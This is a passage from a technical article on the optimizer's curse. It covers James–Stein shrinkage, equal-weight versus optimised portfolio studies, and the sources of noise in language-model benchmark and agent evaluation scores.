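But the theorem is about the total error, which can fall even when the estimate for one candidate gets much worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten quantities, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. James–Stein cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimates of all nine ordinary quantities, but the average squared error for the outlier rose from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris note that, with N quantities, the expected squared error of a single estimate can be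 as much as N/4 times that of its raw score.

This is a serious limitation for someone choosing a winner, because an exceptional candidate is both the most likely to win and the most likely to be pulled too far toward the rest. The textbook chapter's main example uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 turns at bat each in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. The James–Stein predictions had 28% of the total squared error of the raw averages, but they did little better for the leader, Roberto Clemente. He was batting .400, James–Stein predicted .294, and he went on to bat .346. Shrinkage therefore turned an overestimate of .054 into an underestimate of .052.

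Clemente was known to be an exceptional hitter from other seasons, so the other 17 players were a poor guide to his ability. One compromise is to limit how far shrinkage can move any score. With a limit of one standard deviation of the noise, the prediction for Clemente becomes .334, and the group as a whole loses only about 10% of the benefit of shrinkage.

*Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) also points out that the James–Stein guarantee does not extend to any one quantity. It shows that, with the right weight, moving a single noisy estimate toward a biased reference value always reduces the estimate's expected squared error. For a reference value with bias b and variance v, the share of the distance between the two to keep is (b² + v)/(b² + v + σ²), which is the earlier formula with b² + v in place of τ². But b is the reference value's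 bias for this particular candidate, which is unknown.

### When does shrinkage change the choice?

If all the scores are equally noisy and the candidates share one prior, w is the same positive number for every candidate, so shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. This also holds when the prior isn't normal, provided the noise is normal and equal, because the posterior mean then changes with the score at a rate equal to the posterior variance divided by σ², which can't be negative. In both cases shrinkage corrects the reported score but doesn't change which model is chosen or the selection loss.

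Shrinkage can change the ranking when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose model A scores 78% on 100 items and model B scores 76% on 1,000, and both have a prior mean of 70% and a prior standard deviation of 4 points.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 78% | 76% |
| Items | 100 | 1,000 |
| Noise variance, in squared points | 17.2 | 1.8 |
| Shrinkage weight | 0.48 | 0.90 |
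| Shrunken score | 73.9% | 75.4% |

B is now the better choice by 1.5 points, but the posterior distributions imply only about a 69% chance that it is the better model.

Efron and Morris found a larger reversal in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate, 29% above expected, also had by far the least precise measurement. Shrinkage cut its excess to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The second-place city's rate was measured much more precisely, and its excess fell only from 21% to 19%.

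Shrinkage can also reorder candidates when their priors differ. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) shrinks each estimate toward its own machine-learning prediction instead of a common average. If a company had good reason to expect more from a larger model, it could give that model a higher prior mean, and the model could then rank above a smaller one that had scored slightly better on the same number of items.

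### Shrinking a score and shrinking a decision

Shrinking a score toward an average changes what someone believes about a candidate, but it doesn't always change what they do, as shrinking the decision itself toward a default would. In a portfolio, halving every estimated return also halves every position. When someone picks a single model from equally noisy scores, halving every model's distance from the average changes the forecast for each model but not which one they pick.

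A company could instead shrink its decision toward its current model, by keeping that model unless a challenger scores at least three points higher. This rule may change which model the company uses, but it doesn't correct the scores, and it can make the overstatement worse for challengers that succeed. If the two models are equally good and each attempts a separate set of 500 items, a challenger that wins by any margin scores about 1.2 points too high on average. One that wins by at least three points scores about 2.3 points too high, because a larger win takes more luck.

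Shrinkage can sometimes justify keeping the default model. If long use has shown that the current model solves 75% of tasks, it is a better choice than model A, whose score of 78% shrinks to 73.9%. Shrinkage changes the choice here because the 75% is less noisy than the 78%. If the default has the same prior as the other candidates and an equally noisy score, the top scorer also has the highest posterior mean, and shrinkage gives no reason to prefer the default.

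### Is the prior arbitrary?

In the example, the choice between models A and B depends on the assumed prior. A would stay ahead if the prior mean were above about 73.7 instead of 70, or if the prior standard deviation were above about 6.6 points instead of 4. One commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complains that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, makes the deeper objection that even a wide normal prior specifies the exact distribution of true values. Senn calls such priors "infinitely informative about themselves," and establishing that distribution from evidence might take hundreds or thousands of known true effects.

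Using raw scores without choosing a prior amounts to using a flat prior, which treats all true values as equally plausible, however extreme. Gelman argues in *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015) that this is itself a strong assumption, and that in epidemiology it systematically exaggerates the probability of very large effects. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities, of which a standard test selected 932. Intervals based on a flat prior contained the true value for 95% of all the quantities, as designed, but for only 65% of the selected ones. Intervals based on the correct prior contained it for 95% of the selected ones.

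Gelman (2012), in *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics my reactions to Senn*, agrees that nobody can simply write down a prior that captures everything they believe. Someone who could, he says, might as well look at the data and write down the posterior too. But a prior can still be useful if its forecasts hold up on new data. Mudd and colleagues checked this with 167 real experiments, each run twice. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12%, and their adjustable version reduced it by 21%. The raw estimates' 90% intervals already had 92% coverage, so in this sample the benefit came from more accurate estimates, not more reliable intervals.

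## Do equal weights beat optimised portfolios, and does mixing the two help?

Under the 1/N rule, an investor splits money equally among N assets. The rule uses no estimates, so it can't favor an asset whose estimated return happens to be too high, and its expected overstatement is zero. But it ignores every real difference between the assets. An optimizer does better only if it gains more from those differences than it loses by responding to noise.

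### The test of fourteen rules

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal weighting (1/N) with fourteen other rules for choosing a portfolio, using seven sets of monthly returns. None of the fourteen was consistently better. They proposed 1/N as a simple benchmark that any more elaborate method ought to beat, not as a recommended investment strategy.

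The fourteen rules include the plug-in approach and many attempts to improve on it:

- Bayesian rules adjust the estimated returns, for example by shrinking them toward a common value.
- The minimum-variance portfolio ignores expected returns and aims only for the lowest risk.
- Constrained rules forbid short selling.
- Mixtures combine two portfolios, such as the minimum-variance portfolio and 1/N.

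The datasets contain between 3 and 24 assets and end between 2001 and 2004. They cover sectors of the S&P 500, American industries, national stock markets, and portfolios of American stocks grouped by company size and by the ratio of book value to market price.

For each month they tested, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated returns and covariances from the previous 120 months, formed a portfolio under each rule and recorded its return over that month. They therefore tested each portfolio on a return they had not used to choose its weights.

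They judged each rule by its Sharpe ratio, its turnover (the share of the portfolio traded each month) and its certainty-equivalent return, which is the portfolio's value as defined earlier, with g = 1.

The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for six of the datasets, from *1/N*, a draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006). Results for the seventh were almost identical to those for the 21-asset dataset. Some figures for the rules that allow short selling changed before publication, but the conclusion did not. The in-sample column gives the plug-in rule's apparent Sharpe ratio when its weights are chosen and tested on the same returns.

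| Dataset | Assets | 1/N | Plug-in, in sample | Plug-in, new months | Shrunken returns, new months | Minimum variance without short selling, new months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 11 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Industries | 11 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Countries | 9 | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Market, size and value | 3 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
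| Size and value groups, plus the market | 21 | 0.16 | 0.51 | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Size and value groups, plus four factors | 24 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

In all six datasets, the plug-in rule had the highest Sharpe ratio in sample but a lower one than 1/N on new months. It came close to 1/N only when there were three assets, which left few returns and covariances to estimate.

The results for certainty-equivalent returns were similar. Only two were significantly better than 1/N, both from rules without short selling in the 21-asset dataset. They were 0.90% and 0.88% a month, compared with 0.73% for 1/N. The 1/N rule also needed far less trading. In the sector dataset, an investor had to trade about 3% of the portfolio each month to restore equal weights, whereas the plug-in rule required trades worth 119% of it.

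The evidence against the better rules is much weaker. The minimum-variance portfolio without short selling had a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in four of the six datasets. The difference was statistically significant in only one of those four, and 1/N was significantly better in one of the other two. These tests have trouble detecting even large differences. In the sector dataset, the plug-in rule's Sharpe ratio was less than half that of 1/N over 144 months, but the p-value was 0.12, so a gap that large could easily be luck.

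The optimizer's curse also applies to the rule with the best results in the table. Its Sharpe ratio of 0.36 in the 24-asset dataset was the highest of any rule tested there, so it would be a mistake to expect it to do as well again.

### How much data does an optimizer need?

If the investor knows the covariances, the plug-in portfolio's true value averages (S − N/T)/(2g), where S is the squared Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio. Let S₀ be the squared Sharpe ratio of the equally weighted portfolio. An investor who divides the money correctly between that portfolio and cash gets a value of S₀/(2g). The optimizer therefore wins on average only if

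T > N / (S − S₀).

Suppose the best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15 and the equally weighted one has 0.12. With 25 assets, the estimation window T must exceed 25/(0.0225 − 0.0144), or about 3,090 months, and with 50 assets it must be twice as long. DeMiguel and colleagues get similar figures with parameters calibrated to the American stock market, around 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months for 50.

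When the investor must also estimate the covariances, the condition becomes kS − h > S₀, where k and h depend only on N and T. With 25 assets and 120 months, DeMiguel and colleagues' formulas give about 0.44 for both k and h. The plug-in portfolio then can't beat 1/N, or even cash, unless the best portfolio has a monthly Sharpe ratio above 1, and the highest in-sample figure in the table is 0.54.

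This comparison favours 1/N because it assumes the investor knows exactly how much to keep in cash, when that amount actually depends on the same unknown returns.

The in-sample column also overstates what a perfect optimizer could have gained. With known covariances, a measured squared Sharpe ratio is too high by N/T on average. Subtracting N/T from the squared ratio for industries lowers the Sharpe ratio from 0.21 to about 0.15, barely above the 0.14 for 1/N. The ratio for countries falls from 0.21 to 0.14, against 0.13 for 1/N. Any optimizer may have had little to gain in these two datasets. The corrected ratio for sectors is still 0.33, well above the 0.19 for 1/N, so the optimizer probably did miss a real gain there.

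### Was the test unfair to optimization?

Kritzman, who had earlier dismissed error maximization as hype, defended optimizers again with two colleagues. *In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames optimizers' losses to equal weights on estimating expected returns from short rolling samples, which often produces implausible forecasts. With longer samples, or simple but plausible assumptions, optimized portfolios usually beat equal weights on new data. A note of the same name (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2025) restates the case and attributes the success of equal weights to studies that extrapolated five years of returns.

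DeMiguel and colleagues used ten years of returns in their main tests and report similar results with a window that kept growing, so the description above is not quite accurate. But the two sides agree on a good deal, including that investors need better estimates, especially of expected returns. They disagree partly about whether the quality of the inputs should count against the optimizer.

*In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that even a modest ability to forecast returns makes optimization much better than equal weighting. Investors with this ability also benefit from considering more assets, whereas for the plug-in investor every extra asset adds estimation error.

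Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, object that the test's design concentrates on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They propose simple active strategies that trade less, and report that these outperform 1/N.

Some of the extreme turnover comes from the study's design. DeMiguel and colleagues divided each risky asset's weight by the total of those weights, so that they would add up to 100%. When long and short positions nearly cancel out, that total is close to zero, and dividing by it makes every position enormous. In the 2006 draft, the plug-in weights for the industry dataset ranged from about −3.8 million percent to +970,000 percent. However, they also tested portfolios that could include cash, which avoids this problem, and found qualitatively similar results.

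### Did the choice of data favor equal weights?

The simulations behind the long data requirements favored 1/N. Tu and Zhou point out that a single factor, the market as a whole, explains all differences in expected returns in these simulations. The best mix of risky assets is then the market, and equal weights come close to it. With 25 assets and a risk aversion of 3, putting all the money into the equally weighted portfolio is worth 3.89% a year and the best possible portfolio is worth 4.17%, so any estimated rule has little room to do better.

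Small changes to the simulation widen the gap between 1/N and the best possible portfolio. An investor with a risk aversion of 1 should borrow to buy more, and 1/N is worth 6.63% to them, against 12.50% for the best portfolio. In a market with three factors and some mispriced assets, 1/N is worth 3.85% to the more cautious investor, against 14.60% for the best portfolio.

The evidence from real data points the other way. Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive diversification*, suspected that the many later papers claiming to beat 1/N had benefited from their choice of datasets. Li tested thirteen optimized rules that were supposed to outperform 1/N. All thirteen did so on a popular dataset of 25 portfolios grouped by size and book-to-market ratio. But when Li tested them on 6,000 datasets formed at random from individual American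 stocks, none significantly beat 1/N in more than 10% of the datasets, and most were significantly worse on average.

This is strong evidence that success on the popular dataset doesn't generalize to ordinary stocks. It is weaker evidence that the earlier papers were biased, because individual stocks pose a different and probably harder problem. A portfolio of many companies averages out much of the luck that affects each one, so its return is easier to estimate.

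Li also shows in which markets an optimizer can gain the most over 1/N. The maximum gain, (S − S₀)/(2g), rises when expected returns are higher and more spread out, and falls when volatility is higher. Li used these characteristics to predict when a given optimized rule would beat 1/N, and switched between the two accordingly. For all thirteen rules, switching did significantly better than either the rule or 1/N alone.

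### Does the result hold on newer data?

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test with returns up to 2023, a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They deducted a trading cost of 0.5% of the amount traded. Again, no rule beat 1/N consistently across the datasets and performance measures.

But individual rules beat 1/N more often than in the original study. With a 120-month window, Gelmini and Uberti count 19 cases in which one of the original rules had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N, up from 5. For certainty-equivalent returns, the count rose from 2 to 12.

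The 19 cases come from 72 comparisons (twelve rules on each of six datasets) and include results significant only at the 10% level. If every rule were as good as 1/N, luck would produce about seven such cases. Twelve of the 19 are in the two datasets of stocks grouped by size and book-to-market ratio, and Li found that optimized rules look unusually good on this kind of data.

The length of the estimation window made a clear difference. The same count of Gelmini and Uberti's results gives 8 cases with a 60-month window, 19 with 120 months and 24 with a window that keeps growing. On the industry dataset, the plug-in rule's Sharpe ratio was 0.06 with 120 months and 0.39 with the growing window, against 0.22 for 1/N. This supports Kritzman and colleagues' argument for longer samples, although no rule won everywhere even with the growing window.

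Gelmini and Uberti think higher volatility probably explains the extra successes, but they did not test this separately. The replication is also not entirely independent, because four of its six datasets start in 1982. With a 120-month window, about 40% of the months used to judge the rules fall before the original data ended.

They also added an equal-risk-contribution portfolio, which was not in the original study. It gives each asset the same share of the total risk instead of the same share of the money, using estimated covariances but no estimated returns. With the 120-month window, it had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N in three of the six datasets, but by small margins, such as 0.231 against 0.221 for industries.

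### Shrinking the returns and the covariances

DeMiguel and colleagues give an example of the problem shrinkage has to fix. Two assets each have a true expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best split is 50% in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% and gets everything else right, the optimizer puts 635% into it and −535% into the other. The two assets move almost together, so a huge bet on the difference in their estimated returns seems almost free of risk.

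In the 1980s, Philippe Jorion applied the James–Stein idea to this problem. Jorion's Bayes–Stein rule moves every estimated return toward one common value, the estimated return of the minimum-variance portfolio. The share of each asset's distance from that value to keep is

D / (D + (N + 2)/T),

where D measures how far the estimated returns lie from the common value, after adjusting for the assets' variances and covariances. If the estimates differ by little more than noise would explain, D is small and the rule shrinks heavily. It also shrinks more when there are many assets or few months of data. Jorion makes a further adjustment to the covariances to allow for estimation error.

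Shrinking the estimated returns moves the portfolio toward the minimum-variance portfolio because the target is the same for every asset. In the two-asset example, halving the gap between the two estimated returns changes the weights from 635% and −535% to 343% and −243%. The new weights are halfway to equal weights, but the portfolio is still very poor.

This helps explain why the rule did so badly in the fourteen-rule test, where it appears in the table under "shrunken returns". It kept between 34% and 69% of the distance, depending on the dataset. The plug-in weights were so extreme that keeping even a third of the distance could leave far too much of the error. The rule beat 1/N only on the three-asset dataset, and the difference was not significant.

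Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf shrink the covariance matrix instead. Their 2003 version is a weighted average of the sample covariance matrix and one implied by a model in which assets move together only because each responds to the overall market. They choose the weight to minimize the expected squared distance from the true matrix. The market model's matrix is biased, but it requires far fewer estimates than the full sample matrix, which contains 325 variances and covariances for 25 assets.

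Changing the covariances can greatly improve a portfolio, even when the change makes them less accurate. If the investor in the two-asset example used a correlation of 0.9 instead of the true 0.99, the weights would be 106% and −6%. This portfolio is much better because it relies less heavily on a false difference in returns.

DeMiguel and colleagues did not test Ledoit and Wolf's method, but they cite a 2003 study by Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma, which found that sample covariances performed almost as well as shrunken ones when the investor could not sell short. A ban on short selling is itself a kind of shrinkage. If it stops the investor from betting against an asset, it has the same effect on the portfolio as raising that asset's expected return in the optimizer.

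Even with perfect covariances, the overstatement of N/(gT) from errors in the expected returns remains.

### Mixing an optimized portfolio with 1/N

An investor can also shrink the portfolio weights directly. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Nogales (2011), in *Calibration of Shrinkage Estimators for Portfolio Optimization*, study this alongside shrinkage of the estimated returns and covariances.

The fourteen-rule test already included a simple mix of equal weights and optimisation. One rule minimised variance but gave every asset at least half of its equal share, so with ten assets each would get at least 5%. This rule ranked first on Sharpe ratios across the datasets, while 1/N ranked first on certainty-equivalent returns.

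Tu and Zhou work out how much of each portfolio to hold, with a share d in the optimized weights and 1 − d in 1/N.

1. Let A be the value lost by holding 1/N instead of the best portfolio.
2. Let B be the average value lost by holding the optimized portfolio, whose weights are right on average but noisy.
3. The average loss of the mixture is (1 − d)²A + d²B. There is no further term because the errors in the optimized weights average out to zero.
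4. This is smallest when d = A/(A + B), which gives a loss of AB/(A + B).

The minimum loss is smaller than both A and B. If A and B are equal, the investor should put half the money in each portfolio, which halves the loss from holding either alone. Mixing helps for the same reason as diversifying between two assets. 1/N is wrong in a fixed direction and the optimized portfolio is wrong in a random one, so combining them reduces both errors.

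The investor doesn't know A or B, since both depend on the true returns and covariances. Tu and Zhou estimate A and B from the same past returns that they use to build the portfolio, so in practice the mixture can do worse than 1/N.

The table gives the average value in percent a year for a risk aversion of 3, with 25 assets and 120 months of data. The Kan–Zhou rule combines the plug-in portfolio with the minimum-variance portfolio and cash. The MacKinlay–Pástor rule assumes that a single hidden factor drives returns.

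| Rule | Three factors, alone | Three factors, mixed with 1/N | One factor, alone | One factor, mixed with 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | −81.1 | 3.8 | −85.7 | 1.7 |
| Jorion | −7.9 | 5.8 | −12.9 | 1.4 |
| MacKinlay–Pástor | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Kan–Zhou | 1.6 | 5.1 | −2.2 | 3.7 |
| 1/N | 3.9 | – | 3.9 | – |
| Best possible | 14.6 | – | 4.2 | – |

Mixing with 1/N improved all four rules in both markets. In the three-factor market, where 1/N is far from ideal, the mixtures with Jorion's rule and the Kan–Zhou rule also beat 1/N. In the one-factor market, where 1/N is nearly perfect, every mixture did worse than 1/N alone.

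Errors in estimating d, the share put into the optimized rule, account for some of the failures. For the plug-in rule in the three-factor market, the best share was 16%, but the estimates averaged 21% with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The MacKinlay–Pástor mixture should have put 29% into the optimized rule but put in 97%, so mixing hardly changed that rule's results.

Tu and Zhou also tested the mixtures on seven sets of real returns. With a 120-month window, the mixture of 1/N and the Kan–Zhou rule had a higher certainty-equivalent return than 1/N in five of them, while 1/N remained ahead for industries and countries. With 240 months, the mixture was ahead in six. Some gains were very large. On the 21-asset dataset from the earlier test, the mixture earned 29.0% a year against 5.3% for 1/N. But the largest gains came from stocks grouped by size and book-to-market ratio,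 and all the returns are before trading costs.

### Why a smaller overstatement need not mean a better portfolio

Mixing also reduces the overstatement, by an amount that is easy to calculate if the investor knows the covariances and fixes both d and the default portfolio in advance.

1. The measured and true values of a portfolio use the same weights and the same risk penalty. They differ only by the sum of each weight times the error in that asset's estimated return.
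2. The default's weights do not depend on the estimates. Since the errors average zero, this part of the portfolio contributes nothing on average.
3. The optimized weights tend to be larger when the errors are positive. On their own they produce an expected overstatement of N/(gT), and the mixture holds a share d of them.

The expected overstatement of the mixture is therefore d × N/(gT). Halving the optimized share halves it, and holding only the default removes it.

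The quality of the default affects the portfolio's true value, although it does not appear in this formula. The earlier example had 25 assets, 120 months of data, a risk aversion of 3 and a best possible Sharpe ratio of 0.2. Suppose the default is an equally weighted portfolio with a Sharpe ratio of 0.12, combined with the right amount of cash. All values are monthly.

| Share in optimized weights, d | Measured value | True value | Overstatement, in points |
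|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.24% | 0.24% | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.62% | 0.27% | 0.35 |
| 11% | 1.05% | 0.29% | 0.76 |
| 25% | 1.95% | 0.21% | 1.74 |
| 50% | 3.16% | −0.31% | 3.47 |
| 100% | 4.14% | −2.81% | 6.94 |

Moving from 100% to 11% removes most of the overstatement and makes the portfolio much better. Going further, to zero, removes the rest but makes the portfolio slightly worse, because the investor gives up the little useful information in the estimates.

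If the default were cash alone, the overstatement at each value of d would be the same, but the true value when d is 11% would be 0.10% instead of 0.29%. When d is zero, the investor would correctly forecast no gain.

Accuracy and quality diverge further with more data. With 1,200 months of data, the best share to put in the optimized weights rises from 11% to 55%. Keeping the share at 11% would reduce the overstatement from 0.38 to 0.08 points a month, but it would also reduce the portfolio's worth from 0.48% to 0.32%.

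The formula is no longer exact if the investor estimates d from the same returns, as Tu and Zhou do. Lucky returns can then affect both the optimized weights and the share of the money invested using them, so multiplying the average d by N/(gT) may not give the right correction.

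## Where does benchmark noise come from, and what changes when candidates share test items?

In a portfolio, estimation error depends mainly on how many months of returns the investor has. A benchmark score has several sources of error, and extra testing reduces only some of them. Whether candidates share an error also matters for the optimizer's curse, because an error that raises every score equally doesn't change which candidate wins, while an error in a single candidate's score can.

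### Which items are in the test

A benchmark contains only some of the items its makers could have written. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as random draws from an unlimited supply, so that for n items

standard error = √(variance of the item scores / n).

If each item is scored right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share answered correctly. The earlier figure of 2.05 points for a score of 70% on 500 items comes from this formula.

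The formula assumes that items are independent, but often they aren't. The math benchmark MGSM asks the same 250 questions in several languages, so a model that can't solve a problem is likely to miss it in several languages. Miller's corrected formula adds the covariances within each group of related items. For an Anthropic model on MGSM, this raises the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the standard error triples, so its 9,622 questions are about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

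### Randomness in the answers

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part due to differences in difficulty between items and a part due to this randomness. Only the second part shrinks when the model answers each item several times and the results are averaged. Suppose a model's chances of solving the items are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two parts are then 1/12 and 1/6 per item. Averaging two answers to each item cuts the total variance by a third and averaging four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

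A developer could instead set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely word. Miller advises against this. In a true-or-false version of the same example, every item becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. The variance between items triples to 1/4, the same as the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature.

Even a temperature of zero doesn't make a model's answers repeatable, because small rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together. The variation between runs is large for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two agent programs at two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks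 of SWE-bench Verified. Across the ten runs of a combination, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A temperature of zero didn't reduce the variation.

Small differences early in a run can change its outcome. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then phrased its next step differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

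One combination averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The standard-error formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for a single run at that score, so about half of the variance came from the agent's own randomness and half from the choice of tasks.

Other tests of agents found similar or larger effects:

- In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature zero.
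- *AgentLens* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point index over five runs, although half of its 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.
- *AgentSWE* (2026) reports repeated evaluations of the same agent on five benchmarks, with standard deviations from 4.5 to 20.8.

Scores on benchmarks that ask for a single answer can vary much less from run to run. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which tests models on images and video, one model's scores over three runs at temperature zero had a standard deviation below half a point on every task measured. Most of the uncertainty in the scores came from the choice of items.

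Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These figures are for an improvement on the same 500 tasks, and rerunning those tasks can't show whether a different set would have favored the other agent.

### Training runs and neighboring checkpoints

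Training also adds randomness through the model's starting weights and the order of the data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), identical training recipes with different random seeds gave scores that varied about twice as much as the usual error bar of ±3.4 points for a 1,000-item test. Some benchmarks are especially sensitive to this randomness. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) examines eight training runs of a small model and traces much of the variation on HellaSwag and similar tests to wrong options that are almost as plausible as the right one, so a slight change in the model is enough to change its answer.

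Repeating the training of a large model is usually too expensive. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, a study from the Allen Institute for AI, propose a cheaper measure that uses the checkpoints from a single training run. They define two properties of a benchmark:

- Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score.
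- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the average of those scores.

Their data cover 30 benchmarks and several hundred models with between 60 million and 32 billion parameters. To check whether variation between checkpoints is a good measure of noise, they trained twenty one-billion-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order).

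Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. If those checkpoints all had the same true accuracy and their errors were symmetrical, the highest score would exceed that accuracy by about 0.85 points on average.

Heineman and colleagues then tested whether small models' benchmark scores could predict which training data would be best for a larger model. They trained models on 25 datasets and counted how often the small models' scores put a pair of datasets in the same order as the scores of one-billion-parameter models did. A benchmark's ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the orders matched (R² of 0.63), but neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

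With a score based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer, averaging each model's scores over its last few checkpoints raised the success rate for the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging only the small models' scores, the part that affects the choice of data, raised it to 70.7%. The effect was smaller on most individual benchmarks, and the success rate fell slightly on a few. Averaging also improved predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's performance on 20 of the 30 benchmarks. Averaging scores, unlike averaging weights, leaves the models unchanged.

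### The test environment

An agent's score also depends on the computer it runs on. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, originally limited the time and memory agents could use. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran version 2.0 with six resource allowances and found a gap of 6 points between the most and least generous. Extra resources, up to three times the specified amount, mostly prevented spurious failures, but larger allowances helped agents solve tasks they couldn't solve before. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports gains of about 5 to 10 points when the limits on memory and agent time were removed. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench raised the time limit to eight hours per task, which leading models rarely reach.

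A strict time limit distorts a comparison less if every candidate faces it, though it can still favor faster models. The distortion is greater when two developers test their models on different machines, because the difference in machines then looks like a difference in ability.

### When is variation a real difference?

Whether variation between runs counts as noise depends on what someone is choosing. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. In each run, they asked the agent to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the resulting program on a million flights the agent never saw, using the chance that it would rank a late flight above an on-time one.

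Identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the spread of 0.0095 between the six combinations' averages. With three runs each, the weaker of two combinations came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. This variation is noise for someone choosing between combinations, who would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each to overcome it.

For someone choosing one finished program, the same variation is mostly a real difference in quality, because a million test flights measure each program's score to within about 0.0005. Using a separate set of flights to choose the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the score by a median of 0.0081 over a single attempt. Differences between training seeds likewise add noise to a comparison of training recipes, but they may benefit a developer choosing one of the trained models to release.

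### Why errors on shared items partly cancel

When several models take the same test, an unusually easy set of items raises all their scores. Their errors are positively correlated because models tend to find the same items hard. If the covariance of two models' item scores is Cov(A, B), the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n.

With separate items, the last term is zero. Sharing items therefore makes a comparison more precise without making either model's own score more precise.

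Faulty items can also shift scores while barely changing the ranking. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but the rank correlation between the old and new results was 0.958.

The effect on the optimizer's curse is easiest to calculate when the candidates are equally good and their errors are normal, with the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation ρ between every pair.

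1. Each candidate's error is the sum of a common part and a part of its own.
2. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so the winner is the candidate with the highest error of its own.
3. The common part averages zero over possible tests, so the overstatement comes only from the candidates' own errors.
4. These have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), so the overstatement is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors.

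Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rough value for ρ. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same items was usually close to the standard error of one model's score. If the errors were independent, it would be √2 times as large, so ρ must be about 0.5.

In the earlier example of ten equally good models with 500 separate items each, the overstatement was 3.2 points. If the models all attempt the same 500 items and ρ is 0.5, the overstatement falls to 2.2 points. But the common error still moves the winner's score up or down by about 1.4 points in a typical test.

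Each model generates its own answers, so sharing items doesn't remove the randomness in them. Wang finds that when two models share items, this randomness usually contributes more to the error in their score difference than the choice of items does. Sharing items therefore works best when scores are also averaged over repeated answers. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 items, the difference between two models typically has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if they are tested separately. Either sharing the items or averaging many answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

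### How much does sharing reduce the overstatement?

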